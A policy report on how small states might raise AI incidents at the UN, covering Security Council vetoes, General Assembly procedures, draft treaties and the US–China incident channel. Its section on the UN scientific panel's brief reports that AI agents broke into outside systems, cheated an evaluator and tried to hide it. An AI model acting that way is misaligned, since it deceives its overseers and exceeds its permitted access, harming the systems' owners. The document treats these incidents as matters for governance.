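The table gives estimates of how the United States and China would vote on three kinds of AI resolution. These are based on their public statements, which may not predict how they would vote in a crisis.

| What the text would require | United States | China | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about serious incidents | Abstain or for if voluntary, possibly against if binding | For or abstain | Could pass, more easily as a recommendation |
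| Independent evaluation of frontier models | Against | Uncertain, probably against if inspectors are foreign | Veto |
| Limits on training | Against | Probably against | Veto |

Information sharing has the best chance because the United States and China have already agreed to do it with each other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that the two governments would set up a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later, President Xi Jinping called for closer communication with Washington to guard against AI's safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

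For two states, going from warning each other to being obliged to warn the other 191 UN members would still be a considerable step. An American lawyer would also ask who decides whether an incident is serious. A draft that let each government decide for itself would be weaker but more likely to pass.

Independent evaluation means that someone outside the company tests a model. Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Exchanging methods does not give outsiders access to the models, and the White House treats American models as a strategic asset. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that, after the November summit, Bessent said American companies must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in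 cyberattacks. He would probably not welcome a UN evaluator with Chinese staff into an American laboratory, and Beijing would have similar doubts about one with American staff.

Limits on training are the least likely to pass. The United States had told the Council in both 2025 and 2026 that it opposed global governance of AI. In November 2026 President Trump was still against "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI.)

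China has its own reason to object to a cap on training, which could leave it permanently behind if imposed while American companies were ahead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Beijing sees American proposals to limit any capability as "a trap". Sullivan is describing a rival's motives, but China's objections to American chip controls fit his account.

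The American position has moved a little. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would agree on "joint guardrails" for AI, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details or date. If the guardrails include limits on training, a Council resolution could extend them to everyone else. Small states might then face the opposite problem of a rule that two powerful governments wrote without them.

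### The duty to abstain

Article 27(3) of the Charter contains an exception to the veto that could help small states. In decisions under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". If a small state and the United States were in dispute over an AI agent's activity logs, and the Council voted on recommending a joint inquiry, the United States should therefore abstain. The draft could then pass with nine votes from the other fourteen members.

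Members followed this rule in several early cases. In April 1947 Britain did not vote when the Council recommended that it and Albania take their dispute to the International Court of Justice. The dispute was over British warships damaged by mines in the Corfu Channel. Argentina is usually cited as the last clear example, because it did not vote in June 1960 on its complaint that Israeli agents had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from its territory.

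Permanent members have since voted on disputes that plainly involved them. In January 1992 the Council urged Libya to cooperate with American, British and French investigations into the bombing of two airliners. Libya argued that all three countries had to abstain, but they voted and the resolution passed unanimously. The other twelve votes would have been enough to pass it, so nobody had much reason to pursue the objection. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft condemning its invasion of Ukraine. Norway said that Russia, as a party to the dispute, should have abstained in the spirit of the Charter.

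The duty to abstain is easy to avoid because the Charter does not say who decides whether a dispute exists or which states are parties to it. A permanent member can call the problem a "situation" rather than a dispute. If other members put that question to a vote, it can claim a veto over that vote too (the double veto). Elected members may also hesitate to invoke the duty because it applies to them as well. A Council member that was the victim of an AI attack, for example, would have to abstain.

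Article 27(3) does not extend a party's duty to abstain from voting on its own dispute to decisions under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore legally veto sanctions against itself, or a binding order to hand over an AI company's records. The drafters wanted enforcement to require the permanent members' consent, even when one of them was the accused.

A small state seeking a recommendation under Chapter VI should still invoke a party's duty to abstain. It would have to describe its complaint as a dispute with a named government, say in the draft that the Council is acting under Chapter VI, and ask a Council member to raise Article 27(3) before the vote. The host government would probably vote anyway, but it would have to explain why, and some members might find the explanation awkward to support.

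### An AI agency would inherit the veto

Supporters of international control often suggest an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's inspectors report to a Board of Governors, where no country has a veto. If the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards obligations, it reports the breach to the Security Council. The Council then decides whether to impose sanctions, which any permanent member can veto.

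The Security Council's response to IAEA reports has varied with the politics of each case. In February 2006 the IAEA's Board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Council, and the Council unanimously imposed sanctions that December. In June 2011 the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria over a suspected secret reactor. Russia and China opposed the referral, and the Council took no action.

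An AI agency would have a harder job than the IAEA. The five countries that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states also hold the veto. They accept only limited, voluntary inspections, and the IAEA does most of its checking in other countries. An agency for frontier AI would mainly have to inspect companies in the United States and China. If it found that an American company had broken the rules and referred the case to the Council, the United States could veto any penalty.

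The agency might still be worth having. Its inspectors could establish what an AI system had done, and a small state could use their findings in court, in the General Assembly or in talks with the company. The agency could also withhold its services from a state that broke the rules. None of this needs a Council vote. However, inspectors could enter an American or Chinese data centre only if that country's government had agreed to let them in.

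The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included one way around a later veto. Under resolution 2231, a party to the deal could complain of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to block their return. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started this procedure in August 2025. In September, a draft resolution to keep the sanctions suspended got only four votes, and the sanctions returned.

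An AI treaty could copy this "snapback" by setting penalties in advance that take effect unless the Council stops them. But all five permanent members had to accept resolution 2231, and they did so because the penalties threatened Iran. They would be far less willing to set such penalties for their own companies. Russia and China also deny that the sanctions on Iran lawfully returned, so states can still argue about whether to obey penalties that take effect automatically.

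### Draft treaties on superintelligence

Some researchers would keep day-to-day enforcement outside the Council. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that warns of human extinction, would ban the development of artificial superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, propose a similar halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

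Both proposals would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or individual calculations. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many, so companies had already exceeded the proposed limit by 2025. The proposals differ more in who would govern.

| | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
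| Governing council | Fifteen members: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first, with others possibly joining later |
| Voting | One vote each, usually by majority, without a veto | With only two members, neither can be outvoted |
| Checking | Inspections at short notice if a majority approves | Shared monitoring, with room for the two powers' own intelligence |
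| States that stay out | No access to advanced AI chips, and possible "Protective Actions" | Benefits for joining, and sanctions if necessary |

Under the first proposal, eight small and medium-sized states could approve an inspection in the United States against its wishes. This appeals to those states, but it also gives the United States a reason not to ratify the treaty. *If Anyone Builds It* presents the text as an illustration and says that its authors are not experts in international law.

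Scher and colleagues design their council around the present distribution of power, which makes American and Chinese participation somewhat easier to imagine. They would let a coalition led by those two countries "suppress" dangerous AI projects elsewhere. A small state would be protected from other countries' AI systems but would have little say over the two governments most likely to put it at risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

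Neither proposal avoids the Security Council entirely. States may refuse to sell chips to a country that stays out of a treaty, or impose their own economic sanctions. But the Charter allows them to use force only in self-defence or with the Council's authorisation, and Article 103 gives the Charter priority over other treaties. If a coalition wanted to bomb a data centre, it would have to claim self-defence, win a Council vote without a veto, or break the law.

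### The case for the veto, and the case against it

The best argument for the veto is that nobody can safely enforce a decision against a nuclear power. Suppose the other fourteen Council members ordered the United States to shut down a frontier model and it refused. They could not send troops, and few of them would risk imposing serious economic sanctions. The order would go unenforced, and other governments might conclude that they could ignore the Council too.

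The veto also keeps powerful states in the UN. Wang describes it as what the post-war victors required in return for taking part. The UN's founders feared a repeat of its predecessor, the League of Nations. The United States never joined the League, Germany and Japan left in the 1930s, and the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939. An AI regime that drove out the United States or China would have the same weakness, because most of the risky work would take place outside it.

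The objection is that the veto protects the governments with the most responsibility for the danger. A state that hosts a careless AI company can block a modest request such as an inquiry as easily as an order to shut the company down. Publishing a report on an AI accident doesn't require military force, so the enforcement argument justifies a veto on coercion much better than a veto on fact-finding.

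Wang proposes letting two-thirds of the General Assembly and 15 members of an enlarged, 21-member Council override a single veto. Under this rule, states could adopt a duty to report AI incidents even if the United States alone vetoed it. But they could not impose limits on training if both the United States and China objected, because the rule would not override two vetoes.

Wang's reform would abolish the ten elected seats and give permanent seats to the other members of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. Small states such as Latvia and Trinidad and Tobago could never again win seats of their own. The reform would need an amendment to the UN Charter, which any of the five permanent members could block by refusing to ratify it.

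Voluntary restraint in using the veto would not help much either. More than 120 states support a code of conduct against voting down Council action on genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, but an accidental AI attack on a power grid would not normally be any of these.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China would rather discuss AI accidents with each other than accept rules from the Council. They held their first high-level talks on AI's dangers near San Francisco in November 2023 and sent delegations to Switzerland the following year. Four participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and turned the conversation to American export controls. In November 2024 the two countries nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

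The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the US and Chinese governments with its ability to break into computer systems. In September the two countries held a dialogue on AI that China's commerce ministry called the first under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

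On 25 September, two days after the Council's briefing on frontier AI, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one says "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one says "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

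By late November the channel had been agreed, but there was no public evidence that it was working. Two days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The main AI news from that summit was an understanding that humans would always take part in major military decisions. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

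In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy consultant Paul Triolo said the United States and China would each first need a domestic system that required companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to warn each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into computer systems without permission "in either country". That rule would not have covered an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government website.

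The channel could still make everyone safer, including small states, if an early warning stopped one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack by the other. The channel would also give both governments practice deciding which incidents are serious. But a third country has no right to receive a warning, and two rivals might prefer to settle an embarrassing accident quietly.

A small state could base a modest draft resolution on the channel. In it, the Council could welcome the arrangement and invite both governments to warn any other country affected by an incident. China and the United States would find it harder to call this global governance, since the Council would be welcoming something they had already agreed to do. One of them might still object, but the sponsors would be asking it only to abstain, which it could explain at home.

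## Going to the General Assembly when the Council is blocked

A government whose draft resolution on AI fails in the Security Council can take the matter to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly can criticise a state, recommend measures and set up an inquiry, but it cannot order a government or a company to do anything.

The best-known way to bring a blocked matter to the Assembly is an emergency special session. For most AI incidents, though, an ordinary resolution would be easier to get and would have the same legal effect.

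### What the Charter allows

The table sets out the main powers in Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter, with hypothetical examples. It draws partly on the *Assembly for Peace Handbook* (2024), which UNU-CPR, a UN University research centre, wrote at the Assembly's request.

| Article | What the Assembly may do | Possible use after an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Discuss anything within the Charter's scope and make recommendations on it | Recommend that states make AI companies report serious incidents |
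| 11 | Discuss peace and security, and draw the Council's attention to a dangerous situation | Urge the Council to look at the complaint again |
| 13 | Start studies on international cooperation and law | Commission a study of who is liable when an AI agent escapes control |
| 14 | Recommend ways to settle any situation likely to harm "the general welfare or friendly relations among nations" | Recommend a joint inquiry by the victim and the host government |

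Article 14 probably suits an AI complaint best, because a state using it doesn't have to show any danger to international peace. It would be enough to show that an AI agent's break-in had damaged relations between two countries.

Article 11 also requires the Assembly to refer a question to the Council if "action" is necessary. In a 1962 opinion on the costs of UN operations in the Middle East and the Congo, the International Court of Justice held that "action" here means coercive or enforcement action, which only the Council can order. The Court therefore rejected the broader reading, which a host government could argue for, that the Assembly can do little more than discuss such questions.

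The Assembly can create commissions and other bodies under Article 22, but one that works inside a country needs that country's consent. Investigators sent by the Assembly could examine the victim's servers if the victim invited them, but they could not enter an American data centre unless the United States agreed.

### Article 12 and matters before the Council

Article 12 bars the Assembly from making a recommendation on a dispute or situation while the Council is "exercising" its functions on it, unless the Council asks for one. The bar applies only to recommendations, so the Assembly can debate the matter at any time.

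At first, governments thought the rule covered anything on the Council's agenda. In November 1946 the Council took Franco's Spain off its agenda so that the Assembly could deal with it, and a month later the Assembly recommended that members recall their ambassadors from Madrid.

That strict reading did not last. In 2004 the International Court of Justice considered an objection that the Assembly should not have asked it about Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory while the Council was handling the conflict. The Court noted an "increasing tendency over time" for the two bodies to deal with the same matter in parallel, and accepted the practice as consistent with Article 12. It also observed that, under the Uniting for Peace practice, the Council no longer counts as exercising its functions when a veto has stopped it from deciding.

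If the United States vetoed a draft resolution on an AI incident, it would have a weak case for keeping the General Assembly from taking up the matter. Its case would be somewhat stronger if Council members were still negotiating a text.

### How one state gets an item on the agenda

Any UN member can propose an item under the General Assembly's rules of procedure. A government that does so at least 30 days before the regular session opens each September must attach a memorandum explaining the item and, if possible, a draft resolution. A later request must concern something "important and urgent", and a majority of the members voting must agree to add it. The Assembly then normally waits seven days before considering the item, but two-thirds can vote to take it up sooner.

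A General Committee of 28 members first recommends whether to include each item on the Assembly's agenda. The five permanent members of the Council all sit on the committee, but they have no veto there, and the full Assembly decides.

A state can avoid much of this by submitting its draft resolution under an existing agenda item. The Assembly has discussed information technology and international security for more than two decades, and an AI agent's intrusion into a ministry's computer systems would fit that subject well enough.

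General Assembly recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the members "present and voting", and abstentions do not count as votes. This is an advantage over the Council, where abstentions can defeat a draft. A government that depends on American aid but sympathises with the victim can help in the Assembly by abstaining. In 1986, the Assembly adopted its resolution on the Nicaragua judgment despite 47 abstentions.

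### Uniting for Peace, step by step

The Security Council was able to support the defence of South Korea in the summer of 1950 because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. After the Soviet delegate returned, the United States wanted a way around his veto. The General Assembly adopted resolution 377 A, Uniting for Peace, on 3 November 1950 by 52 votes to 5, with one abstention (UN General Assembly, *Uniting for peace*, 1950).

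The procedure has four steps:

1. The Council fails to act "because of lack of unanimity of the permanent members".
2. There appears to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.
3. Nine Council members, or a majority of UN members (now 97), request an emergency special session.
4. The Assembly meets, if it is not already in session, and recommends what states should do.

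Most governments and scholars think a threatened veto satisfies the first step, according to UNU-CPR's *Uniting for Peace* (2024), but some scholars insist on an actual one. A sponsor can avoid this argument by putting its draft to a Council vote and letting the permanent member veto it.

No permanent member can veto the Council's request for a session, but the Council must vote on it, so a letter signed by nine members would not be enough. In 1950, some delegates doubted whether Council members could call a session without a formal vote, and the sponsors changed the text to require one, according to the UN General Assembly's drafting record.

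The other way is slower but does not depend on the Council. Any member can ask the Secretary-General to call a session, and the Secretary-General then asks the other members whether they agree. UNU-CPR counts twelve uses of the resolution, eleven for emergency special sessions and one for a debate on the 1971 India–Pakistan war in a regular session. The Council started eight and the wider membership four.

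The resolution says that the Assembly "may" meet within 24 hours of the request, and in practice it has sometimes taken longer. Speed mattered more in 1950, when the Assembly met only from September to December. It now stays in session for most of the year. Members can also adjourn an emergency session and resume it years later without a new veto, as they have done since 1997 with the session on Palestine.

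Once it meets, the Assembly can recommend "collective measures", including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (UN General Assembly (1950)). For a threat to the peace, it can recommend only measures short of force. At the 1982 session on the Golan Heights, for example, the Assembly asked states to cut diplomatic, trade and cultural relations with Israel. It could ask governments to stop buying a company's AI models until the company handed over its activity logs, though each government would decide whether to comply.

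The resolution adds no new legal powers. Everything the Assembly can recommend in an emergency session, it can also recommend in an ordinary one.

### Suez and Ukraine

The Assembly used the procedure against permanent members over Suez in 1956 and Ukraine in 2022. It moved quickly both times, but with very different results. Votes are listed in the order for, against and abstaining.

| | Suez, 1956 | Ukraine, 2022 |
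|---|---|---|
| Veto in the Council | Britain and France, 30 October | Russia, 25 February |
| Council vote to call the session | 7–2–2, 31 October | 11–1–3, 27 February |
| Assembly's first meeting | 1 November | 28 February |
| First resolution | 64–5–6, 2 November | 141–5–35, 2 March |
| Main demand | A ceasefire and withdrawal behind the armistice lines | Immediate and complete Russian withdrawal |
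| What happened | Britain and France left by late December, and Israel by March 1957 | Russia did not withdraw |

Israel, Britain and France had attacked Egypt after its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal. The Council then had eleven members, so seven votes were enough to call the session. On 4 November the Assembly voted 57 to none, with 19 abstentions, to give Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld 48 hours to plan an international force. Egypt agreed to let the force in, and it became the UN's first armed peacekeeping force.

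The Assembly deserves part of the credit for the withdrawal because the UN force gave Britain and France a respectable reason to leave. But the United States also opposed the attack and refused to help Britain support the falling pound until British troops pulled out.

The Assembly held another emergency session that month, after Soviet troops crushed the uprising in Hungary. It condemned the intervention, called on the troops to leave and later set up a commission of inquiry. No government was willing to put comparable pressure on Moscow, and Soviet troops stayed in Hungary until 1991.

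The Assembly achieved the most over Ukraine when it used its own powers. In April 2022 it suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. The Assembly elects that body's members, so the decision took effect without Russia's cooperation. In November 2022 it recommended an international register of the damage Russia had caused, by 94 votes to 14, with 73 abstentions. The Council of Europe set up the register the following year.

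Support fell as the resolutions' demands grew. About 140 states voted to condemn the invasion, but only 94 voted for the register. A resolution expressing regret over an AI intrusion might likewise win many more votes than one calling on the host government to pay for it. A register of damage could still be a useful model, since a group of willing states can run one and a victim can keep its claim on record until someone agrees to discuss compensation.

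### Whether an AI incident would qualify

The sponsors would first need a veto, which could be hard to get. If the United States persuaded enough friendly members to abstain, the draft would receive fewer than nine votes and fail without a veto. The sponsors could still argue that the permanent members were divided, but their case would be weaker.

They would also have to persuade other governments that there "appears to be" a threat to the peace. The Assembly makes this judgement itself, without needing a Council finding under Article 39. Still, every emergency session so far has dealt with armed conflict, military intervention, occupation or foreign rule.

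An AI agent could plausibly qualify if it was still disabling hospitals in several countries or had set off a military confrontation. An intrusion that ended months ago, such as the one Australia disclosed in September 2026, almost certainly would not. A general fear of losing control of AI would be a difficult case, because governments disagree about how likely the danger is and the resolution was written for crises.

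A government with a strong case could ask the Council members that voted for its vetoed draft to call an emergency special session of the General Assembly. If nine members voted for the draft, they would have enough votes to call one. Some might refuse, though, because convening the whole UN to discuss an American company is more provocative than voting for a mild text on AI.

An emergency session would attract more attention than an ordinary debate, which may justify the effort if an attack is continuing. Otherwise an ordinary resolution is usually the better choice. After Russia had vetoed several drafts on Syria, the Assembly created a body in December 2016 to collect evidence of serious crimes there. It acted in a regular session, by 105 votes to 15 with 52 abstentions, without invoking Uniting for Peace. Syria's government did not cooperate, but the investigators gathered evidence elsewhere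 and helped prosecutors in other countries.

A similar body on AI incidents could collect logs from victims, record testimony from former employees and preserve copies of malicious software. It would be much weaker if the developer kept its records secret. The Assembly would also have to fund it, and many members might be reluctant to pay for a permanent investigation after a single break-in.

### A debate after every veto

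Since 2022, Resolution 76/262 has required the General Assembly's president to hold a debate within ten working days of any Security Council veto, unless the Assembly is meeting in an emergency special session on the same situation. Nobody has to request the debate or win a vote to hold it.

The UN reported that the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Its co-sponsors included France, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China or Russia. Just Security's *The U.N. General Assembly’s Veto Initiative Turns One. Is it Working?* traces the idea to growing frustration with vetoes that blocked action against mass atrocities.

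Under the UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast*, the Assembly invites the Council to send it a special report at least 72 hours before the debate. The government that cast the veto may speak first, and every other member can then reply. A small state that spoke last in the Council, or did not get to speak there at all, would have another chance to give its account.

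There is little sign that the debates have changed how permanent members vote. UNU-CPR's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, updated August 2026) lists 20 occasions since the resolution on which permanent members cast vetoes. Fourteen led to debates under the resolution, but the Assembly adopted no resolution in any of them. It took up the other six in emergency sessions.

The same governments have also vetoed similar texts more than once. Russia vetoed a draft on cross-border aid to Syria in July 2022, faced a General Assembly debate that month, and vetoed another such draft a year later. The United States vetoed several drafts on Gaza. By April 2024, many ambassadors were complaining of six vetoes on Palestine and Gaza in six months, according to UN Geneva's *General Assembly debates Security Council's rising veto use* (2024).

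The debates may have prevented some vetoes, though nobody can count them, because a government that abstains to avoid a debate rarely says so. But the repeated vetoes suggest that any effect is small when a permanent member cares about the outcome. The Assembly has tried to make the debates more useful by asking its president to write summaries with "recommendations for action".

The debate would still give a state harmed by an AI system a useful deadline. Within days of a veto, the state would know roughly when the Assembly would meet, and it could use the time before then to collect co-sponsors for its own resolution, which the Assembly would have to vote on separately.

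### The Assembly's resolutions on AI

The Assembly has done far more on AI than the Council, mostly by consensus. On 21 March 2024 it adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. Neither resolution is binding or covers military AI. But a small state could quote the first to Washington, since the United States drafted it and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it.

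The resolution on military AI followed in December 2024, with only Russia and North Korea voting against it. It affirms that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report back. The resolution is useful for a debate about weapons, but it barely addresses a commercial agent that escapes during a test.

The Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025, creating two permanent bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together once a year to discuss it. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations.

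The consensus broke when the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026. The United States called for a vote and lost it 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that Russia, China and European allies of the United States voted in favour.

Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links to a state-owned bank. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" and said the UN should concentrate on core missions such as international peace and security. A state that brought an AI attack to the Security Council could quote that statement back to the United States. Doing so probably would not win the argument, but it would make it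 harder for the United States to say the matter belonged in the Assembly.

### The first full Global Dialogue

The Dialogue began with a launch meeting in New York on 25 September 2025. Unlike the Council's debate the day before, it left out military AI, as Klare (2025) noted in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The first full meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

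The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, which is not an agreement among governments. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI can help development if governments weigh its risks.
- Unequal access to computing power, data and skills decides which countries benefit.
- Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular.
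- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would object to any of these, and none is specifically about loss of control or incident reporting. Civil-society groups had asked the co-chairs to go further and include "red lines", among them a ban on AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

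A state that wants help with frontier risks cannot assume that the Assembly's majority shares its priorities. For many governments, having too little AI is a more immediate problem than losing control of a very powerful system, so their emphasis on access to AI is understandable.

The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs are the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, one of the UN's smallest members. A small state that wanted a session on AI incidents could approach them now, without needing nine votes in the Security Council.

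### The Panel's brief on AI agents

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, two days before the Council's meeting on frontier AI. It examined what OpenAI's agents did between May and July, including the attack on Hugging Face. According to the brief, some of the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and no human directed the individual steps.

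The Panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that three things researchers had warned about had now occurred together outside a laboratory: the agents had "misaligned" goals, which conflicted with what people intended, they were able to pursue those goals, and nothing around them prevented it. The Panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones, but it did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or how soon one might happen.

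The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) makes two observations that would help a state preparing a complaint. It finds that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, which is a good argument for reporting them internationally. It also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security". A sponsor could use that phrase in the Council, and it is striking because the panel's mandate excludes military AI.

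The brief makes no recommendations, although dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* presented it as a call for action. The brief describes how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage accidents and leaves the choice to governments. A diplomat could cite it as evidence of a problem but not as UN support for a particular rule.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accuse the Panel of treating corporate misconduct as a technical mystery. They say it paid too much attention to the agents' goals and too little to the company's oversight and legal liability. They also criticise the Panel for not being open about how it works. The United Kingdom had raised a related concern in February, when it asked the Panel's members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

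The first criticism is partly unfair, since the Panel said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. But a victim state would do well to emphasize those lapses, as Tucker and colleagues do. The state can ask a company why it left a network connection open, but it has nobody to hold responsible if the explanation is that the model had a misaligned goal.

### What these bodies can and cannot do

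The Assembly's bodies give small states more regular access than the Council. The Panel reports every year and sends its assessments to all members at the same time, according to the United Nations. The Dialogue is open to all members. Whether the Council meets on AI has depended on which state held its presidency. Governments do not have to approve the Panel's findings, so the United States cannot remove a sentence it dislikes, as it could from a Council presidential statement.

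The main weakness, apart from the lack of binding force, is the Panel's limited access to developers. It based its brief on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR, and other research. It apparently had enough information because both companies had published accounts. If a company said nothing after an accident, the Panel could not demand its logs. The Panel had already warned in its July report that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves, according to UN India's *AI explained*.

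Neither body was designed to settle disputes. The Panel can explain how an AI agent might have broken into a hospital network, but it has no mandate to decide whether a company owes the hospital compensation. The victim would instead have to negotiate, sue, or persuade the Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion.

Some governments want a stronger institution. On the day the Panel released its brief, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared alongside the Assembly that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". Guterres welcomed the declaration and noted its call to explore an international body that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds.

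Without American or Chinese consent, the Assembly could create a body to set standards and convene meetings, but could not give it a right to inspect American or Chinese companies. The 22 countries might therefore do better to start with incident reports from willing states and ask the United States and China for access later.

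## What small states have achieved at the UN, and at what cost

Malta started the negotiations that produced the modern law of the sea, Trinidad and Tobago revived the idea of an international criminal court, and Vanuatu got the UN's highest court to rule on climate change. None had a seat on the Security Council at the time. All three went through the General Assembly and first asked for something most governments could accept.

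The small states also waited six to fifteen years for a result. The United States, which hosts the most frontier AI developers, has joined neither the law of the sea convention nor the criminal court, so these campaigns bound it less than they bound the countries that joined.

| Campaign | First step | Coalition | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta, the seabed | A new Assembly agenda item and a speech, 1967 | Mostly developing countries | 15 years | UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, 1982 |
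| Trinidad and Tobago, a criminal court | A request to the Assembly, 1989 | Caribbean states, then about 60 governments and many campaign groups | 9 years | Rome Statute, 1998 |
| Vanuatu, climate change | A student campaign, 2019 | 18 core states and 132 co-sponsors | 6 years | Advisory opinion, 2025 |
| Marshall Islands, nuclear disarmament | Lawsuits, 2014 | Campaign groups, but no other state | 2½ years | Cases dismissed, 2016 |

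### Malta and the seabed

In 1967 international law did not settle who could mine the ocean floor beyond national waters. That August Malta, which had about 300,000 people and had been independent for three years, proposed an agenda item on the seabed to the General Assembly. Its ambassador, Arvid Pardo, gave a long speech to an Assembly committee on 1 November. He warned that technology would soon let a few rich countries exploit the seabed or put weapons on it, and he wanted states to treat the seabed as the "common heritage of mankind".

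Seven weeks later the Assembly set up a committee of 35 states to study the question. In 1970 the Assembly adopted Pardo's principle by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. Negotiations on a full convention opened in 1973 and ended in 1982, when states adopted it by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions.

The United States voted against the convention, mainly because of its rules on mining. Negotiators rewrote those rules in 1994 to suit industrialised countries, but the United States still has not joined. In April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters.

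Pardo was disappointed too, because the convention gave coastal states rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Much of the wealth he had hoped to share became national property.

States acted sooner on his worry about weapons. In February 1971, a little over three years after his speech, they signed a treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed. The United States and the Soviet Union had drafted it together because each wanted to keep the other's weapons off the ocean floor. States might agree on a narrow ban on using AI to build biological weapons about as quickly if the United States and China both wanted it.

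### Trinidad and Tobago and the criminal court

UN lawyers drafted a statute for an international criminal court in the early 1950s, but the Cold War stopped the project. In August 1989 Trinidad and Tobago's prime minister, Arthur Robinson, asked the Assembly to revive the project. He wanted a court that could try international drug traffickers, who could overwhelm the police and judges of a small Caribbean state.

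In December the Assembly asked the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, to study the idea. The Commission finished a draft statute in 1994. The Security Council created separate tribunals for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and for Rwanda in November 1994, and many governments came to prefer a single permanent court to a new tribunal after each war. States adopted the Rome Statute in July 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States and China voted against it.

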